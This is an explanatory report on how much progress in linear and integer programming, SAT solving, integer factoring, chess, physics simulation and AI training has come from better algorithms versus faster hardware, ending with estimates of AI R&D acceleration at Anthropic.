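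*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), by Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold and colleagues, made a broader comparison using solver versions from both ends of that period. It also covered integer programs, in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. A solver first ignores this condition and solves the remaining linear program. If the answer is 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, then repeats the process on each. It can avoid much of this splitting by adding cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

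| Average speedup, about 2001 to 2020 | From hardware | From algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

In this period, algorithms improved by about 12% a year for linear programs and 23% for integer programs, while hardware improved by 17%. Linear programming algorithms had earlier doubled in speed every year on Bixby's planning model. Progress in integer programming seems to have slowed too, since the advisers' report cites a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008, or about 83% a year.

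The slowdown is probably smaller than these rates suggest. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages considerably understate progress in algorithms, because modern solvers can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones can't finish in any reasonable time. The speedup on these problems can't be measured, so the averages exclude them.

### Logic solvers

Logic solvers, or SAT solvers, handle problems like 3-SAT, but with conditions of any length. Engineers use them to check chip designs for faults. The simplest method guesses values for the variables one at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. GRASP, a program from 1996, also identified the guesses that caused the contradiction and added a new condition to rule out that combination for good. Chaff, from 2001, made the same approach much faster by checking only conditions that a new guess might affect.

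In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested modern solvers on a computer from about 1999 and solvers from around 2000 on a modern computer, using the same 200 problems and time limit. The best modern solver finished slightly more than 100 problems on the old computer, while the best old solver finished slightly more than 90 on the new one. Modern solvers on the modern computer finished nearly all 200. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

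Counting solved problems requires no special treatment of unfinished ones, but the counts can't be converted into a speedup. If the problems a solver missed would have taken it centuries, even a computer a thousand times faster would hardly raise its count.

Annual solver competitions show progress over shorter periods. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that organisers had used in consecutive competitions, two years apart, between 2007 and 2011. The hardware was identical in 2007 and 2009 and similar in 2011. These times fell by an average of 19% a year, and by more on harder problems. The annual reduction was 9% for problems that had taken less than a second, 14% for those that had taken up to 100 seconds, and 24% for longer ones. A few problems took between two and ten times longer than before.

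Grace summarises the improvement as 5–15% a year, although most of the averages in the report's tables are higher. Even those averages are far below the gains in Marques-Silva's examples, where the time to solve one problem fell from 311 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds two years later. Marques-Silva picked problems that illustrated rapid progress, whereas the competition organisers had to choose theirs before seeing the results.

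### Factoring and the number field sieve

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company that sold the system published a list of such products as a challenge. Most are named for their length in decimal digits, such as RSA-129, but some are named for their length in bits, such as RSA-896, which has 270 digits.

The fastest general methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, to factor 1,649, take the squares of the numbers just above its square root and subtract 1,649:

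- 41² − 1,649 = 32
- 42² − 1,649 = 115
- 43² − 1,649 = 200

None of these results is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80², so 1,649 divides (41 × 43)² − 80², which equals (1,763 − 80) × (1,763 + 80). The greatest common divisor of 1,649 and 1,683 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The results 32 and 200 were useful because all their prime factors are small, which makes it easy to combine them into a square. The quadratic sieve searches for millions of such results by marking off those divisible by each small prime, then solves a large system of equations to find a combination that works. As the number to be factored grows, the results grow roughly with its square root, so fewer and fewer have only small prime factors. The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, works in an enlarged number system where it can use much smaller values. For a number N, the two methods need approximately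 this many steps:

- quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))
- number field sieve: exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The number field sieve's running time grows more slowly than the quadratic sieve's because its formula has a power of 1/3 in place of 1/2. It replaced the quadratic sieve as the record-setting method in 1996 and has held the record since. The table shows some of the main records.

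| Number | Digits | Year | Method | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 1994 | Quadratic sieve | About 600 volunteers |
| RSA-155 | 155 | 1999 | Number field sieve | A large group from January to August, including nine days on a Cray supercomputer |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2020 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 2026 | Number field sieve | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2026 | Number field sieve | About 30 GPU-years |

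The details for 1999 come from *Integer factorization records*, and those for 2020 come from *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU is a chip originally designed for graphics that does thousands of calculations at once.

Running the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve on the same number and machine separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026) reports such tests alongside a new GPU version of the quadratic sieve. CADO-NFS, a free package that includes both methods, factored a 100-digit number on a 96-core server in 292 seconds with the quadratic sieve and 263 seconds with the number field sieve, so the choice of method makes little difference at this size.

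The number field sieve took about 30 GPU-years to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. Januszewski and Heinrichs's program would need several million GPU-years if the growth they measured between 100 and 155 digits continued. This is a long extrapolation, and only its order of magnitude is meaningful, but it suggests that the number field sieve reduces the computation needed at this size by a factor of 100,000 or more.

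Better code for the same method gives smaller gains. On the same server and the same 100-digit number, YAFU ran the quadratic sieve about 2.4 times as fast as CADO-NFS did. Factoring the 140-digit number RSA-140 with a quadratic sieve took about 6,000 core-hours in 2020, and YAFU's developer has since reduced that to 1,791.

Januszewski and Heinrichs also used their program to factor RSA-155 again in July 2026. The main stage took less than 11 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the final stage took about as long on one GPU. The 1999 team used a better algorithm but needed more than half a year. Faster chips and code written to suit them more than made up for the inferior algorithm.

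### The records of September 2026

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), this broke a record that had stood since February 2020. Lu's record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis factored the larger RSA-896 with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number's two prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher using idle GPUs.

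The RSA-260 and RSA-896 records both came from existing methods. Lu factored RSA-260 with the number field sieve, using a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, according to a Slovak summary of Lu's technical account (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped move the slowest parts of the program to GPUs and tune its settings. For RSA-896, Weis likewise used Claude to adapt existing software to GPUs, and the work took ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

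It is harder to establish how much of the advance came from code and how much from computing power. Hall reports in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing. That would be about 8,100 core-years on the processors used in 2020. Lu's computation took 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of those cores.

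That ratio exaggerates the gain because a GPU costs far more than a processor core, so comparing costs is fairer. Lu estimates that the whole computation would have cost $414,000 at market prices, and that sieving, the search for useful results, cost about a tenth of the previous publicly known level. Sieving took 3,813 of the 4,900 GPU-days. The tenfold reduction combines better code with better-suited chips, and the crossed test can't separate them because the old program doesn't run on GPUs and the new one requires them.

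However, it is enough to explain both records. By the formula above, RSA-896 needs about seven times as much work as RSA-250, so it may have cost less to factor than RSA-250 did six years earlier. The formula also implies that RSA-896 needs 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu. The second record therefore came mostly from more computing, with little sign of a further gain in efficiency.

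AI mainly saved programmers' time. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), an assessment of threats to internet encryption, estimates that AI shortened the work by a factor of four to eight. Lu needed only about three weeks to get from the first prompt to the factors. This saving may explain why two records were broken in one month after six years without any, though it doesn't show up as a speedup of the program.

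Most RSA keys in normal use have 2,048 bits, which keeps them safe from this kind of progress. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Older 1,024-bit keys are more exposed. The threat assessment estimates that factoring one would cost $30 million, and in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

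A better method could change this much faster than better code could. Late in November, rumours spread that an AI company had found one, but Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) found no confirmation from Anthropic or OpenAI. Rousseau (2026) made a theoretical advance in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proving that an algorithm that makes no random choices can always factor N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best earlier guarantee was roughly the fifth root of N. The new result doesn't make existing programs faster, because the running time of the number field sieve already appears to grow more slowly than any fixed power of N, though mathematicians haven't proved that it always does.

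### Chess programs against faster computers

Chess offers a convenient form of the crossed test, because an old program can play a new one on the same computer. Ratings on the Elo scale express the result. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Grace cites a comparison of two versions of Rybka, the strongest chess program of 2006. Version 4.1 was rated about 200 points above version 1.1 on equivalent hardware, so none of the difference came from faster computers. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%.

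Converting 200 points into a multiple of computer speed requires knowing how many points a faster computer adds, and estimates differ. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of the chess machine Belle play each other with different search depths. Each extra move of lookahead added around 200 points for players rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger players. In 1991 David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a program needs to run six times as fast to search one move deeper. Together these figures imply about 77 points for each doubling of speed.

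The gain from doubling processor speed seems to have been smaller for later, stronger programs. In 2008 a Swedish rating list switched to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by an average of 120 points. Grace subtracted estimates for the extra cores and the operating system, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubled processor speed, compared with the usual figure of 60 on chess forums.

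Rybka's 200 points are equivalent to running on a computer ten times as fast if each doubling of speed adds 60 points, or a hundred times as fast if each doubling adds 30. Grace concludes that hardware could account for about half of the rise in chess programs' ratings over four decades, but calls the estimates very noisy. Hardware could also account for about half of the gains in Go programs, which, like chess programs, benefit less from faster hardware as they get stronger.

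In 2020, Michael Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* made the opposite comparison, estimating how well a modern program would play on an old computer. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a leading modern program, would reach the same level on an ordinary 100-megahertz PC from 1994. By this measure, better algorithms had reduced the computing needed by a factor of roughly 100, or ten years of hardware progress. Chess programs based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow hardware, so the answer again depends on which modern program is tested.

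### Simulating gravity

The largest ratios come from physics. The N-body problem is to calculate how a large number of stars or particles move under their mutual attraction. According to a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, hardware contributed a factor of 10⁷ to progress on this problem over 30 years, and software contributed 10¹⁰. For sparse linear systems, the sets of equations behind many engineering simulations, hardware contributed 10⁴ and software 10⁶ over 25 years.

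In the N-body problem, the speedup from better algorithms depends mainly on the number of bodies. The direct method calculates the force between every pair, which takes about n² steps for n bodies. In 1986 Josh Barnes and Piet Hut published a method that sorts the bodies into nested cubes and treats a cube as a single mass when it is far enough away relative to its size. This takes about n log n steps. A year later Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin made the number of steps proportional to n by describing each group of bodies more accurately.

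If the constants were equal, replacing n² steps with n would make a program n times faster. A simulation of a million stars would run a million times faster, and a speedup of 10¹⁰ would require ten billion stars. At that size, the direct method would take 10²⁰ steps for each moment of simulated time, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. Nobody ran the direct method on simulations that large, so the figure of 10¹⁰ mainly reflects how much larger simulations have become. The methods are also not quite equivalent, since the faster ones approximate the forces that the direct method calculates exactly.

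The 10⁷ gain from hardware doesn't depend on problem size in this way. Multiplying it by the algorithmic gain of 10¹⁰ gives a total gain of 10¹⁷, but only for simulations of ten billion bodies.

### Grace's comparison across six domains

Grace collected many of these measurements to see how quickly algorithms improve in general. Grace's report covers logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, integer programming and related planning problems, and machine learning. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware, and gives the report's purpose as informing debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

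Grace's main finding is that gains from algorithms have been roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware. This makes most sense as a comparison of growth rates. If hardware became 1,000 times faster over some period, algorithms growing at half the rate would have contributed a factor of about 32, and algorithms growing at the same rate a factor of 1,000.

The finding is less precise than its wording suggests. The domains range from logic solvers, which improved more slowly than hardware, to integer programming, where some solvers doubled in speed each year. For factoring, Grace couldn't tell how much hardware had contributed, even though computing power grew ten-thousand-fold over the two decades studied. Progress in machine learning was measured as percentage accuracy, which has no agreed conversion into speed. For several domains, Grace subtracted an estimate of hardware's share from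 the overall progress, so any error in that estimate carries over to the figure for algorithms.

Grace is open about most of these problems and calls the report "a collection of first glances". The sample may favour algorithms that improved quickly, because people are more likely to write about them. The examples from physics and integer programming came from sources that had selected them after the fact, in some cases to argue for more funding. Easily measured skills may also improve faster than others, because developers work towards the measurements. But developers also sacrifice some speed to make programs general and easy to maintain. AI Impacts repeats the 50–100% figure "with low confidence".

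Hanson saw a draft of the report and thought it strange that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates. Large companies develop chips through centralised research, while algorithms come from scattered individuals, mostly working on their own special problems. Hanson considered several common causes, such as better programming tools, but favoured the idea that better hardware leads to better algorithms. There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need fast computers to try them out. Hanson later added that people may already know of better algorithms that won't become useful until computers can handle larger problems.

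If Hanson is right, governments should subsidise research on hardware more than research on algorithms, because better algorithms will follow anyway. Programs that improve their own algorithms would also have less chance of huge gains, since they would still have to wait for faster chips. The theory can be tested, because single processors have improved slowly since the mid-2000s. If it is right, algorithms that run on one processor should have improved more slowly since then, while parallel algorithms should have kept improving at the same pace.

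Linear programming fits this prediction, since its solvers' annual gains slowed from a doubling to 12%, but that may be because researchers had used up the best ideas. The similarity Hanson set out to explain is also weaker than it looked in 2013. Sherry and Thompson later surveyed 113 algorithm families and found that nearly half had hardly improved.

Neglected ideas don't always have to wait for better hardware. Ralph Gomory described cutting planes in 1958, but most developers of integer-programming solvers thought them useless until the mid-1990s, when researchers found that adding many at once worked, although adding them one by one had failed. Faster computers made that experiment easier but weren't obviously necessary for it.

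Factoring supports Hanson's later suggestion better. The number field sieve is faster than the quadratic sieve only for numbers above around 100 digits, and nobody factored a number that large with a general method until 1988. If someone had invented the number field sieve ten years earlier, it would have been slower than the existing methods on every number that computers could then factor.

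## Algorithmic efficiency gains in AI training

An AI company can build a more capable model by using more training compute or by using better training methods. Running old and new methods with the same amount of compute would separate the two effects, as it did for solvers, but nobody trains a large language model with ten-year-old methods on a modern amount of compute. Researchers instead estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new ones. For roughly the decade to 2023, their estimates range from less than 100 times to 22,000 times as much, mostly because the gain depends on the size of the training run.

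### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a company's old training method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²² ÷ (2 × 10²¹) = 5. The company can reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute, or it can use the full 10²² FLOP with the new method to get a better model. The old method might have needed 5 × 10²² FLOP to match that model.

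The gain may differ between small and large training runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with compute C ÷ f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f(10²²) is 5, but f(10²⁴) could be 2 or 50. A "method" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the network's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the balance between model size and amount of data.

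A related measure, effective compute, combines the gains from better methods and larger compute budgets. If a new model used twice as much compute as an old one, and its method needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this growth as the factor by which the old model's team would have had to increase its compute to match the new model's performance, given about three months to adapt its methods to the larger budget. The team would need that time because methods that work in a small training run often break down in a large one.

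Researchers estimate these gains in two main ways. The first is to collect the dates, training compute and results of past models and fit a formula to them. Researchers count any improvement over time that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. This method captures every kind of innovation, including those that companies kept secret, but it doesn't show which ones mattered. The second is ablation, in which researchers remove one innovation from a modern model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance. This shows how much each innovation contributed, but it is usually too expensive to do on large models, and researchers can only test the innovations they think to remove.

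### Early estimates from historical models

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown estimated progress in image recognition using AlexNet, a neural network that won a major contest in 2012 and helped start the present AI boom, as their target. Gundlach and colleagues report that by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less training compute. Efficiency thus grew about 1.7 times a year, much faster than general-purpose processors were improving by then.

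Ho and colleagues made a much higher estimate for language models in 2024. They analysed hundreds of models and concluded that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that efficiency rose nearly threefold a year, halving the compute needed every eight months, although a 22,000-fold gain spread evenly over eleven years comes to 2.5 times a year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so added compute still contributed more than better methods did.

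Developers with the largest budgets tend to use the most efficient methods, so researchers fitting a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

### What ablations can explain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the factor of 22,000. They started with a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

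| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer's calculation, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function that the network applies to its intermediate results | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the adjustments as training proceeds | Under 1.05 |

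They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The modern model is a Transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, which can refer directly to every earlier token in the passage. Together, the changes, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at this scale, which is less than the product of the individual gains.

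Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for three innovations they didn't test: a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Including them brings the total to 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than Ho's figure.

### Gains that grow with scale

Much of the missing factor may come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

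loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between designs. The 1.9 is an estimate of the text's entropy, the part of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for Transformers with 2017 components. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removed 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of a Transformer's.

This small difference compounds as compute grows. An LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Each time the Transformer's compute grows 10-fold, the LSTM's has to grow 21-fold, so the efficiency gain from using a Transformer slightly more than doubles.

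| Where the two designs are compared | Gain from LSTM to Transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | 77 |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 |

The last figure assumes that the developer divides the budget between model size and data in the way that was usual before 2022. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, which later compressed Wikipedia so well.

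Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. With a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give imply these two plans:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Hoffmann's rule | 6 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²², so rebalancing gives a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the same formulas give a gain of about 18, because Kaplan's rule leaves models increasingly short of data as they grow. This calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

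Multiplying 352 by 3.7, and by 2.6 for the innovations that help equally at every scale, gives a total gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. That is nearly twelve doublings of efficiency, of which more than ten came from the Transformer and the rebalancing. Ho's estimate is 6.5 times as large. Better data and tokenizers, which this total leaves out, could explain much of the difference.

### How much rests on extrapolation

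The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from very small models. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The curves fit the results closely, but the training compute used in 2023 was roughly 100,000 times more than the experiments covered.

Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that if the true difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller than they measured, and the curves still passed through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Ho's 22,000 is within this range.

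The comparison may also understate the LSTM's performance, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings could raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gain. Plain gradient descent also seemed much worse than newer rules for training Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Two other estimates at intermediate scales are fairly close to the factor of 77 that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2017. Ho and colleagues attribute a factor of 60 to the Transformer, and a 2025 study by Sanderson and colleagues puts it at 20 to 50 for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The evidence that Transformers gain more at larger scales is therefore reasonably good, but the total for 2023 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

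Counting operations also misses some benefits of these innovations. Some mainly stop large training runs from failing. FlashAttention organises a Transformer's calculations so that the chip spends less time moving data. This makes training faster without reducing the number of operations (FLOP), so a study of efficiency per FLOP does not measure the gain.

### The choice of reference

If an innovation helps more at larger scales, measured progress can continue after researchers stop inventing anything. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with the same method but a larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year, their historical rate, the method's gain over an LSTM will rise by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer will stay at a factor of 2. A forecaster would therefore measure rapid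 algorithmic progress with the LSTM as the reference, but none with the ordinary Transformer.

The same effect gives rich developers larger gains than poor ones. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic efficiency may have improved only 20-fold, compared with a 32-fold gain in hardware over ten years of Moore's law. Only developers who could afford the largest runs saw gains of thousands of times. They are also the only ones who can reliably discover the innovations behind those gains, because cheap tests tend to miss them.

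Past training methods benefited from growing budgets. This matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed, because new methods couldn't benefit in the same way. Davidson shows how to correct for this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

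Davidson expects the real correction to be modest, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and budgets don't grow much in that time. This reasoning seems right for a company's internal figures, but it doesn't apply to the historical totals, which compare modern methods with LSTMs after budgets had grown by many orders of magnitude.

### Better data or better models

The early estimates treat data mostly as part of the method, but data may deserve more attention than the network's design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that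 resembles its own training data.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, developers could draw on the whole web and use a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

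The factor of 12 is much larger than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allow for data. They cite a comparison in which most historical web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other, though the best new one had a claimed gain of 10. Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks, since developers choose filters that raise scores on such tests.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity and learns more from carefully chosen text, while a large one can still benefit from a great deal of mediocre text. Strict filtering would also leave so little data that a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Better recipes may have helped most by making enormous training runs possible, which a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

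### Six times a year, with wide error bars

Estimates from finished models give higher annual rates. Epoch AI combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It then modelled each model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the method. To estimate k, Epoch needed models that differed in compute but not in method. It found enough data for only three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168, so multiplying compute by e, about 2.72, raised capability by 0.168 units.

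Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Achieving the same yearly improvement by adding compute would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate of six times less compute each year comes from this calculation.

Because k is in the exponent, modest differences in its value have large effects. The two older LLaMA families give rates of 5× and 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Epoch is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, so Epoch's full range is 1× to 50× a year. The model also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Epoch acknowledges this but lacked the data to correct for it.

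A rate of 6 times a year doesn't directly contradict the 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues found, because they measured pretraining up to 2023, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that followed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though those models also cost much more to run.

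### Catching up with an existing model

Unlike the lower estimates, the highest ones, 16 to 60 times a year, measure how quickly the compute needed to match a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. They come from comparing the first model to reach a score with later models that reached it using less compute.

Critics object that the result depends on a few wasteful models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose one company reaches a score with 10²⁶ FLOP when the best methods needed only 10²⁵. If a rival matches it a year later with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute used has fallen 50-fold, but the best methods have improved only 5-fold. The critics expect the rate to be close to earlier estimates once such models are excluded.

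The fast decline is real. After a company reaches a new capability wastefully, others soon match it at a small fraction of the cost, which matters for predicting how long a dangerous capability will stay out of reach of smaller developers. The critics accept this but think it calls for two separate rates, depending on how efficient the first model was. Using two rates is better, because someone who applied the 60-fold rate to a model that was already efficient would expect cheap copies much too soon. The 60-fold rate is also unsuitable for forecasting progress at the frontier.

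### Algorithms and compute at Anthropic

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its recent models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP supports this. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that many of the models took far less, and that some of those under the limit advanced the frontier. If a company's models improve rapidly while its training runs stay under a fixed limit, much of the improvement must come from something other than larger runs.

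We can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain from these statements, because they don't include how much compute the old methods would have needed. McCandlish's figure also covers only single training runs, not the experiments that led to them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### METR's assessment of acceleration

Anthropic's algorithmic progress may also have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

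Progress was already fast in that earlier period. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of that index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

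*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

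"Twice as fast" is measured in index points, and it implies a much larger increase when converted to compute. On Epoch's scale, the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, about 0.3 from better methods and 0.25 from more compute. If the total doubled to 1.1 and compute grew as before, better methods would have to supply 0.85 units. With k at 0.168, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 150 times a year, compared with 6 before. Epoch's k comes from older models and is too uncertain to take this figure literally. Still, either methods at Anthropic have improved extraordinarily quickly, or the conversion between capability and compute no longer works for models whose capability depends so much on reinforcement learning.

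### A jump or a faster trend

Some readers of METR's graph see a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. They attribute the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, a larger kind of model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this reading defensible for the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

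The two readings can also be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew the graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper than before, fitted it quite well. If so, progress has sped up, but less than METR's figure implies. This pattern is hard to distinguish from a steady doubling because there are so few models after the jump.

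Before METR published its assessment, Todd had listed several other possible causes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't keep repeating, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. Models may also have been gaining general skills as agents that would make further progress on such tasks easier. Todd doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to explain the change.

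The compute explanation is less likely because METR had access to internal data, and the later internal models make a one-time catch-up less likely too. According to 机器之心, an unreleased model from November scored well above the company's strongest released one. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026, though the causes may be quite different.

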